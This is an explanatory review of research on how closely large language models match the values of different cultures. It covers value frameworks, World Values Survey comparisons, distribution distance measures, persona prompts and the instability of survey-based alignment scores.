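# Cultural value alignment of large language models: measuring and steering values with codebooks and persona prompts

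## What it means for a model to match a culture's values

Cultural value alignment is the degree to which a large language model's responses agree with the values of a particular community. A large language model generates text using statistical patterns learned from very large collections of text. English dominates these collections, so researchers suspect that the models favour the outlook of English-speaking societies, even though the same few models serve people in most countries. A typical study asks a model questions from a social survey, compares its answers with those of human respondents, and tests whether an instruction or further training narrows the gap.

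The instruction is usually a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated attributes such as nationality, age or religion. Some persona prompts name only a country, while others describe a subgroup, meaning people in a population who share one or more demographic attributes, such as Malay respondents aged 55 to 64. The central question is whether a model given such a prompt reproduces the subgroup's values, and whether it does so equally well for all subgroups.

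### Values, knowledge and fluency

A cultural value is a priority or standard of what is desirable that is widely shared in a community, though members hold it to varying degrees. Much of the vocabulary in this research comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as beliefs tied to emotion that refer to desirable goals (Schwartz, 2022). People use values to judge actions and other people, and each person ranks them by importance. Values also apply across situations, whereas norms and attitudes usually concern particular actions or objects. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gives a Thai example in which the norm is that people generally avoid criticising others directly, and the value is that avoiding harm or offence to others is important.

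Values are only one part of culture. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four parts that matter for language technology: linguistic form and style, the common ground of shared knowledge, the topics people care to talk about, and values. A model can do well on one and badly on another.

Fluency in a language, for instance, does not guarantee knowledge of the culture. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 factual questions about local culture in 11 language groups, then tested 21 leading models on them. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 67.9 percent correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 55.1 percent. Chen and colleagues call this mismatch between fluency and knowledge an "Illusion of Cultural Alignment". However, each question has a single verifiable answer, so the test measures knowledge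 of a culture and not agreement with its values.

A model can be fluent in a language without matching its speakers' values. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared opinions in model responses with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, those that performed better in a language also agreed more closely with the survey data, and this held in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this relationship was positive and statistically significant only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models agreed less with the population. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the scores are old, but the inconsistency between the two families is still a reason not to infer value alignment from a language benchmark.

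A model with accurate knowledge of a culture may also fail to act on it. *The Culture Within* describes tests of three open models on 9,261 everyday scenarios from 75 countries. With only the country named, the models picked the locally documented behaviour from two options in 76 to 87 percent of cases, but recommended it in free-form advice in only 58 to 75 percent. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) reports a near-zero correlation between a model's knowledge of a culture and how respectfully it answers. Matching a culture's values may not be enough to match its style of communication either. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) points out that a model might endorse hierarchy in a questionnaire and still write a blunt workplace email.

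### The frameworks and the survey

Three theories of values and one large survey recur throughout this research.

Schwartz's theory has ten basic personal values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism falls partly under openness to change and partly under self-enhancement.

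Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* scores countries from roughly 0 to 100 on six dimensions:

- individualism, or how far people feel independent of larger groups;
- power distance, or how far the less powerful accept that power is unequal;
- masculinity, which covers toughness and sharply separate gender roles;
- uncertainty avoidance, or unease with the unknown;
- long-term orientation, or readiness for a changing world;
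- indulgence, or freedom to follow one's impulses.

Hofstede warns that variation within a country can be considerable and likens the results to rough climate maps.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduce the differences between societies to two axes. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains that the first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the weight of religious doctrine. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how freely individuals plan their lives, regardless of obligations to kin. Answers to ten survey questions are enough to place a country on the map.

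The World Values Survey (WVS) is a source of data, not a theory. Its researchers have questioned people about their beliefs and values in waves since 1981, in over 120 countries according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page, and an eighth wave began in January 2024. Studies in this field compare models with WVS data more often than with any other human data. Because WVS records describe individuals, researchers can regroup them by age, religion or ethnicity to set a target for a subgroup, such as older Malay respondents. A Hofstede score or a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map describes a whole country, so it can't provide that target.

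### A working definition

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) define a model as aligned with a community's values if, across many different situations where culture matters, what it writes or does matches the "distribution of value-grounded judgments" among the community's members. The definition accompanies Re3Culture, a dataset of such judgments from four Asian communities.

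The definition covers what a model writes or does, as well as the multiple-choice options it selects. It requires many situations, because a person who values both obedience and independence may put one first in a legal matter and the other first when choosing a career. "Value-grounded" means that reasons matter too, since two people can give the same answer from different priorities. Using a distribution allows for disagreement within the community. The definition leaves unclear whether a model should match what people personally endorse or what they believe their community expects. Yao and colleagues collected both sets of judgments from each participant. The two are similar but not identical, so a study has to specify which one the model should match.

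Most experiments test something narrower. Rystrøm and colleagues, for example, reduce each topic to the share of people in favour, and measure alignment as the rank correlation between the human shares and the model's across topics. This measures whether the model ranks the topics by popularity in the same order as people do, so a model whose support for every topic was 20 points too low would still get a perfect correlation.

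### Average, modal answer and distribution

For a single question, "matching the group" can mean matching its average, its modal answer (the option most members choose) or its whole response distribution (the share choosing each option). Suppose a group answers a question with four ordered options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", in shares of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. If the options count as 1 to 4, the average is 3 and the modal answer is option 4. A model that always picks option 4 matches the modal answer, but it is one point above the average and shows none of the group's disagreement.

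Two distances put a number on the mismatch. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

½ × (|0.1 − 0| + |0.2 − 0| + |0.3 − 0| + |0.4 − 1|) = 0.6

Total variation distance equals the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to coincide, here 60 percent. It ignores how far apart the options are. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account by measuring the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. To turn the group's answers into the model's, 10 percent must move three steps, 20 percent two steps and 30 percent one step, a total of (0.1 × 3) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) = 1.0. Dividing by 3, the longest possible move, gives a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.33, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (all the group's answers at one end and all the model's at the other).

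Two further invented models show how much the choice of target matters.

| Shares on options 1 to 4 | Average | Modal answer | Total variation from group | Normalised Wasserstein from group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group: 10, 20, 30, 40% | 3.0 | 4 | – | – |
| Model always picks 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Model always picks 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Model reverses the group: 40, 30, 20, 10% | 2.0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

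Each of the three models scores best on at least one measure. The model that always picks 3 has the right average and the smallest Wasserstein distance, but the worst total variation. The reversed model has the best total variation, even though it leans towards disagreement where the group leans towards agreement. Wasserstein distance suits ordered options if the steps between them are similar in size. Total variation is safer when the options have no order, as in a list of qualities to teach children.

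Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, recommend comparing distributions instead of averages, since groups of people and language models both produce a spread of answers. But a model can match a whole population perfectly and still be wrong about its subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct a case with two subgroups of equal size, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two subgroups still gets the population's 50 percent exactly right. The total variation between the model's answers and the population's is zero, but for each subgroup it is 0.6.

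This hypothetical case shows why a model's agreement with a country as a whole cannot show whether it matches the country's subgroups. Estimates of people's answers are also less certain for smaller groups. If 40 percent of a subgroup favour an option, a random sample of 25 members will estimate that share with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so some of the measured distance between the model and the subgroup will be noise.

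### Default values and values on instruction

The values a model expresses depend on the prompt, so it has no single set of answers to compare with a population. Its default values, expressed when the prompt names no group, can differ sharply from those it expresses when told to represent a particular group.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured both the default match and the match on request. They put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to five OpenAI models, first with an instruction to answer as an average human being, then as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They placed the answers on the map and measured the straight-line distance to each country's position. By default, GPT-4o landed close to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and far from Jordan (4.10). Naming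 the country cut the distance to Jordan to 0.36 but raised the distance to Finland to 2.43. On average the distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71 percent of countries. The good default match with Finland therefore did not show that the model could represent Finns on request. Since each country is one point on the map, the experiment tested averages and did not measure the spread of opinion inside a country.

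Arif and colleagues collected free-form advice from language models. When no country was named, the advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) more often than those of other countries, by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

The use determines which of the two properties matters. Rystrøm and colleagues study defaults, with the language of the prompt as the only cue, reasoning that ordinary users seldom state their nationality. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents cares about the instructed values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) studies these in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tests whether naming a country moves the models' answers towards that country's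 response distributions on 101 WVS questions.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Matching a distribution is one of several ways in which a model might respect disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues separate three:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public regards as acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a particular perspective or group when a prompt asks for it.
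- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference between these aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under the Overton aim, a good response covers expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. Under the steerable aim, a model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility should argue coherently from that priority. Under the distributional aim, if residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent across these positions, the model's answers over many runs should split the same way. Meeting one aim doesn't guarantee meeting another. A model may list every position without reflecting how common each is, or respond strongly to a persona prompt by exaggerating a stereotype.

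Cultural alignment usually counts as a form of steering, as it does in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The subgroup question combines steering with distributional matching. The persona prompt steers the model, and comparing its answers with the subgroup's response distribution tests whether the steering was faithful. Less work has addressed subgroups than countries. Among the 29 works that Wu and Bodhwani could sort by both aim and reference group, ten pursued distributional matching for countries or regions and five for subgroups.

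### Matching is a descriptive standard

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls distributional pluralism a "descriptive approach", and the label fits every comparison with survey data. If 60 percent of a community agree that men have a better claim to scarce jobs than women, and a model agrees 60 percent of the time, the total variation distance between their answers is zero. This shows that the model reproduces the community's opinion, but not whether the opinion is right or whether a model should express it to someone who asks for advice about hiring.

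Hershcovich and colleagues describe the resulting conflict between respecting the values of different cultures and avoiding language technology that entrenches attitudes harmful to some of their members. Outsiders who correct a culture's values risk imposing their own, but leaving those values alone can abandon vulnerable groups. The researchers advise working with members of the culture, who are best placed to judge what can appropriately be challenged.

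The frameworks are not neutral either. The World Values Survey's announcement of its 2023 map describes the worldwide drift towards secular and self-expression values as "emancipatory moral progression", which is a moral judgement as well as a measurement. *GYROval* (2026), a value benchmark whose two axes come from cross-national survey research, warns that such axes rank societies in a way that can be disputed, and that the index behind them does not measure the same thing in every cultural zone.

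Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that matches a population's distribution of opinions will express a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it. They suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. Someone then has to decide what is reasonable on grounds other than how many people hold each opinion.

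## Putting survey questions to a model

Survey studies of language models follow roughly the same six steps:

1. Select questions, usually from a survey that thousands of people have already answered.
2. Write the prompt, which describes the respondent, asks the question and fixes the form of the answer.
3. Collect the model's answers.
4. Decide what to do with refusals and unusable replies.
5. Combine the answers into a score, a position on a map or a response distribution.
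6. Compare the result with human data.

A model can give different answers to the same question because it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and normally picks among them at random. Researchers can ask the question many times and count the answers, read the probabilities directly, or ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. They can also set the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero, so the model nearly always gives its most probable answer.

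### The cultural map procedure

Tao and colleagues asked OpenAI's models the ten map questions, which cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, priorities for the country, and the qualities children should learn at home. For homosexuality and abortion, the model gives a number from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), while for children's qualities it chooses up to five from a list of eleven.

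Each prompt began with a sentence such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", followed by the question and an instruction to reply with only the answer. Repeating a prompt at a temperature of zero would have added little, so the researchers instead used ten wordings of the opening, including "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results. Only GPT-3.5-turbo refused to answer any questions. It refused those on homosexuality and abortion, which left it without a position for Libya.

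To turn ten answers into two coordinates, the researchers used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sums of survey items that capture as much as possible of the variation between respondents. The data were 393,536 human responses from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, collected between 2005 and 2022. The first weighted sum, PC1, corresponds to the axis from survival to self-expression values, and the second, PC2, to the axis from traditional to secular values. Together they capture 39 percent of the variation. A rescaling gives the position on the map:

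x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The model's answers go through the same calculation, using the means, standard deviations and weights from the human data. The mismatch with a country is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two points:

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

The calculation treats the model as another human respondent. It assumes that answers that correlate in people, such as those on God and abortion, also correlate in a model. Rystrøm and colleagues object to the same assumption in studies that apply Hofstede's formulas to models.

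### Default positions and the effect of naming a country

With no country in the prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4 to Australia, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4o to Finland. Jordan was the furthest country from all four. The answers of all five models, including GPT-3, leaned towards self-expression values, but they varied on the axis between traditional and secular values. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional.

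The table compares each model's mean distance from the countries when the prompt names the country and when it does not. OpenAI released the five models between 2020 and 2024.

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries with a better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
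| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries where alignment improved is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. GPT-3 has one of the highest shares, yet its mean distance fell by only 12 percent, compared with 35 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's remaining distance of 1.57 is large, about the same as the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

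Some of the failures have a simple explanation. GPT-4o's default was already close to Switzerland (0.45 map units away) and Luxembourg (0.59), so almost any movement would have made the match worse, though not necessarily by the two units seen in both cases. Taiwan is harder to explain, because it began 2.40 units away, which left plenty of room for improvement, and ended 3.94 away.

### The map with newer models

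Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the default procedure with twelve models and the 88 countries that had complete data. In their replication, GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18). This is 0.45 units from (3.35, 0.50), the average position they give for the GPT models in the original study.

| Model | Developer's region | Self-expression (x) | Secular (y) |
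|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | US | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | US | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Llama3.1-8B | US | no position | no position |
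| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | no position | no position |

All ten models with a position are in the self-expression half of the map, so that part of the original finding holds. Their average, (2.97, 0.59), is also close to the original average. But the individual models are widely scattered, and two of the Qwen models are so secular that they fall outside the plotted area. A model can therefore be in the self-expression half without resembling a Western country. The exact coordinates deserve little weight, since changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units.

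The two positions are missing because the models refused some questions. Llama3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion in every wording, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained further on Arabic text, declined the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the questions that best separate cultures are also the ones safety training is most likely to make a model decline. Answers are therefore not missing at random, and a study that drops models with incomplete answers loses some of its most useful cases.

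Tao and colleagues offered three possible causes for the self-expression lean: English prompts, the mix of training text, and the values of developers in the United States. The Chinese models are evidence against the third as a full explanation. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect the survey method itself, but they asked every question in English, so they could not test the effect of language. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) provides some of the missing evidence by comparing ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries, using the WVS and a questionnaire on moral values. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting them in Chinese reduced this lean only slightly, so English prompts can't be its main cause in that study.

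### Comparing answer distributions

A country's position on the map does not show disagreement within the country. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared response distributions instead. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the WVS. They tested one model from Anthropic, where they worked. Each prompt ended just before the answer letter, so they could read the model's probability for each letter instead of sampling answers.

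They scored each question as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the shares of a country's respondents, then averaged over questions. To calculate this distance, one first averages the two distributions, P and Q, option by option to get a midpoint M. Then:

JS distance = √(½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M))

KL(P, M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over the options of p × log₂(p/m), where p and m are an option's shares in P and M. With base-2 logarithms, the JS distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Like total variation, it does not depend on the order of the options.

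One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.1 percent of Russians chose it. If all other answers count as one option, the model's similarity is 0.55 with the United States and 0.22 with Russia. The model is clearly closer to Americans, but it puts nearly all its probability on one side of a question that divides them.

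Across all the questions, the model's default answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. In a test of six countries, asking the model how someone from a given country would answer made its responses most similar to that country's. On individual questions, though, the change could be far too large. By default, the model gave a probability of 0.8 percent to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When it was asked how a Russian would answer, the probability rose to 73.9 percent, though only about 31 percent of Russians hold that view.

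Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have the same effect. When the questions were in Russian, the answers still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians.

Many commercial models no longer provide the probabilities of their answers, but researchers can ask them to state a distribution. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate how adults in a country would divide among the options for each of the ten map questions. They repeated each query ten times, averaged the estimates and placed the results on a version of the map that weights its items equally. Distances on this version are smaller than on Tao and colleagues' map, so only relative changes are comparable.

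With no country named, the four models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the latest survey positions of 40 countries. Most of this distance is unavoidable because the countries are scattered, and even a model at the exact centre of the map would be on average 0.40 units from them. Naming the country cut the distance to between 0.15 (Gemini) and 0.24 (Qwen). This is a reduction of 60 to 70 percent, about twice GPT-4o's reduction in the older study.

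The comparison is not entirely fair, because estimating how a population would answer is a different task from answering as one of its members. Daryani and colleagues chose the format because earlier research had found that stated distributions recover human opinion better than repeated sampling does. Their result shows that recent models know national averages fairly accurately, but it doesn't show that a model will use this knowledge when a persona prompt asks it to answer as a Thai or Nigerian respondent.

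The models' estimates were also somewhat out of date. For the average country, a model's estimates best matched a survey wave 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, and adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

### Letting the model write the opinions

Rystrøm and colleagues asked a model to imagine surveying a group of random people on a topic and to write down what each person said, instead of choosing from answer options. A second model, GPT-3.5-turbo, labelled each statement as for, against or neither. The alignment score was the rank correlation between the shares in favour among these statements and the survey shares. The researchers collected 300 responses for each combination of model and language, of which 111 to 299 were usable.

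The method is closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice form is, and it produces a range of opinions. It also depends on a second model's labels and assumes that a prompt in Danish represents a Danish user.

Better language ability was associated with closer alignment for Google's Gemma models but not consistently for OpenAI's, where its estimated effect ranged from 0.11 in English to −0.19 in Dutch. Self-consistency, meaning how similar a model's opinions were when the researchers repeated a topic, predicted alignment better than language ability did. The best alignment scores were only around 0.4.

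The researchers also tested whether each model matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where the language is native. All six models did in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. For most pairs of countries studied, the shares in favour correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that matches Americans will partly match Danes too.

### How Western is the default?

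Although these studies used different questions, answer formats and models, most found that default answers are closer to those of Western populations than to those of other regions. The evidence is strongest for a lean towards self-expression values and weaker for a specifically American lean. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* compares only two countries, so it cannot distinguish an American lean from a broader Western one, and three of the four GPT models with a reported nearest country were closest to a Nordic country or the Netherlands. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models answering as a "typical person" fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. The fit also varies within the West. Among the European countries surveyed in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), models fit Sweden best and Bulgaria worst.

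A model may also be far from even its nearest country. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 WVS respondents in a space with one dimension for each of Schwartz's ten values. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from their nearest country. The models' answers also tended to vary less than people's. Of 21 representative models, 11 showed less variation than the most uniform national group. On this evidence, saying that a model has Swedish or American values overstates the match, even if Sweden or the United States is its nearest country.

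When the prompt names a country, the remaining errors no longer follow a simple divide between Western and non-Western countries. Daryani and colleagues found that three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, but Gemini did not. Iran's placement was the most accurate, and those of Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five least accurate.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) finds a similar exception in advice on personal dilemmas. Across ten countries, three leading models gave answers that were on average more individualist than WVS data would suggest, most of all for Nigeria. The answers for Japan were too collectivist, which the study attributes to traditional stereotypes of the country. Instructing the models to be less individualist everywhere would bring their advice closer to Nigerian values but further from Japanese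 ones.

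## How stable survey-based scores are

A model may answer the same question differently when only its format changes, so a score can depend on the questionnaire as well as the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identify three assumptions behind survey studies of cultural alignment:

- Stability: a model's alignment with a culture stays much the same when the form of the test changes but its meaning does not.
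- Extrapolability: alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment with it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model take the perspective of a particular culture.

They tested each assumption on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs, so random sampling explains little of the variation they found.

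### The order and form of the answers

Khan and colleagues tested stability on 180 questions with four ordered options from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset by Durmus and colleagues. In one test, they reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". In another, they asked models for the full text of the chosen option instead of its number. Human answers from 15 countries had a between-country standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and these format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that. Reversing the options could therefore move a model further than a typical country is from the average.

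One cause of unstable scores is that models favour certain answer positions or labels. *GYROval* cites an earlier test in which LLaMA-30B answered 1,000 questions whose correct answers were evenly spread over A to D. The model chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent.

The order of options also affects answers to value questions. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presented pairs of responses in both orders to 35 configurations of open models. Order significantly affected the choice in all 18 configurations with enough valid answers. Ten favoured the first position and eight the second, deviating from an even split by up to 16 percentage points. Because the favoured position varies, a fixed order can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. The usual remedy is to ask each question in every order and average the answers.

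Models may also favour one end of a scale regardless of the statement. *GYROval* reports a 2026 study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include items worded in opposite directions. People who rated one set highly tended to rate the other low, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, but models that rated one set highly tended to rate the other highly too, with correlations between +0.61 and +0.81.

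How a model generates its answers also matters. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models. The models gave either a score alone or their reasoning followed by a score, using either random sampling or greedy decoding (equivalent to a temperature of zero). Libovický scaled the answers from 0 to 1 and measured their mean squared difference from human averages. Between countries, this difference ranges from 0.009 (United States and United Kingdom) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran).

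Greedy decoding matched American averages worse than sampling did in all eight combinations of model and answer format. When Mistral gave its reasoning first, for example, its difference from Americans was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. With sampling, the model is about as close to Americans as some other Western populations are, but with greedy decoding it is nearly three times as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians.

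A model can also match people's average answers well even when its answers correlate differently from theirs. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs for models, then measured the distance between the resulting correlation tables. The distances between national populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while Mistral's distance from Americans was 1.62 in the same setting that produced its excellent average match. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the cultural map that models' answers correlate as people's do.

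### Preferences in a hiring task

A model's stated values might be unstable even if its decisions are consistent. Khan and colleagues therefore added an indirect test. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of cover letters for technology jobs in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. This gave 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters, and their preferences between the two versions were used to measure their cultural leanings.

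The researchers varied four features of the task: whether the models compared two letters or rated each separately; whether the scale had four, five or six points; whether the models took the role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach; and whether they gave two to three sentences of reasoning with the rating. The table shows the size of each effect, and † marks those significant at the 1 percent level. The columns use different statistics or scales, so only effects in the same column are comparable.

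| Dimension | Comparing or rating separately | Number of scale points | Role | Giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069† | 0.293† | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168† | 0.088† | 0.064 | 0.487† |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067† | 0.367† | 0.770† |
| Masculinity | 0.076† | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283† |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046† | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102† | 0.043 | 0.338† | 0.298 |

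Thirteen of the 24 effects are significant, with at least one on every dimension. However, some of the changes were more substantial than reversing a list. The hiring manager's prompt mentioned "an organization focused on improvement and progress", while the prompts for the other two roles had no such phrase. This may help explain why the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation. The researchers also took these manipulations from survey research, where they shift people's answers too. Since no people rated the letters, the experiment can't show that models are less stable than people at this task.

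### From a few values to a whole culture

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models. Each model answered Hofstede's 24-question survey as a typical person from each of its countries. The researchers then sorted the countries into clusters with similar scores, first using all six dimensions and then every possible subset of them. They measured agreement between the clusterings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance.

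The agreement was close to chance when the subset contained only a few dimensions, and it rose above 0.8 only when the subset contained most of them. Some increase was inevitable because a larger subset shares more data with the full set. The same pattern appeared in the human data, where countries that resemble each other on one or two dimensions often differ on the rest. A model that matches a country's individualism score may therefore still fail to match its attitude to authority.

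### Steering towards a country

The steerability test reused the 180 opinion questions, which the models answered for each of 15 countries under two prompts. Under the first, a model had to imagine being from the country and convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answers. Khan and colleagues built the second prompt, which contained example answers, using DSPy, a program that searches for effective prompts. They gave DSPy half of the questions and human answers to learn from and kept the other half for evaluation.

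The study treated each set of answers as a point in a space with one dimension per question and compared distances. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries under the first prompt, and 1.94 times under the optimised prompt. Even for the best single model, the ratios were 5.66 and 1.38, so a country's human answers were on average closer to another country's than to those of a model told to represent it.

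The size of these ratios should be interpreted with some caution, because a country's answer to a question summarises many people, while a model at zero temperature picks one option. On a question with four options, a model that picks a group's most common answer can be a full point from the group's average. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is 0.33, nearly three times the between-country standard deviation. If the human data are averages, some of the measured distance comes from comparing a single choice with an average. The large gap between the two prompts is harder to explain this way, and it means that a poor result under one persona prompt does not establish how well a model can represent a group.

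### Adding a neutral option

*Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues, reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Its prompts forced the model to choose between two outcomes, such as saving people in one country or in another. Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced choice had helped produce these differences.

A replication paired the original study's 11 countries in every combination and in both orders, and asked GPT-4o which person's life it would rather save. One version of the question had four options, from "strongly prefer" one life to "strongly prefer" the other, and a second version added "no preference" in the middle. With four options, the model favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. With five, it chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50.

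It is not obvious that either format shows the model's real preference, because a forced choice can turn a negligible difference into a ranking and a neutral option can hide a slight preference. The ranking in this experiment depends on leaving out the neutral option, so any report of it should say so. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and look for variations that overturn their results, but they do not conclude that survey-based evaluation is always invalid.

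### The noise-to-signal ratio

Khan and colleagues show that answers move, but a researcher also needs to know how much movement is too much. Nguyen and Ahmad propose a noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) for each combination of model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. σ_seed measures how much answers to the same prompt vary across random seeds, the numbers that determine the outcome of random sampling. σ_prompt measures variation across 30 wordings of the opening instruction, which consist of ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones. The denominator, σ_culture, is the spread between the average answers of the different models. A ratio above 1 means that the combined noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

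When Gemma2-2B rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, its answers had a standard deviation of 1.62 across ten seeds and 1.52 across 30 wordings, while the spread between models was 1.90. The two standard deviations add up to 3.14, which is 1.65 times the spread between models, so the question cannot reliably separate this model from the others.

Adding the two sources of noise is a strict choice. If they are independent, the usual way to combine them is the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give 1.17 here. This formula would bring some ratios just above 1 to below 1, but none that are above 1.41.

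Of the 117 combinations with enough answers, 49 had a ratio above 1, including 14 above 2. Large commercial models were not always stable. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while GPT-4o-mini exceeded it on only two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded 1 on one question, but its ratios are minimum estimates because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and the researchers recorded its seed variation as zero.

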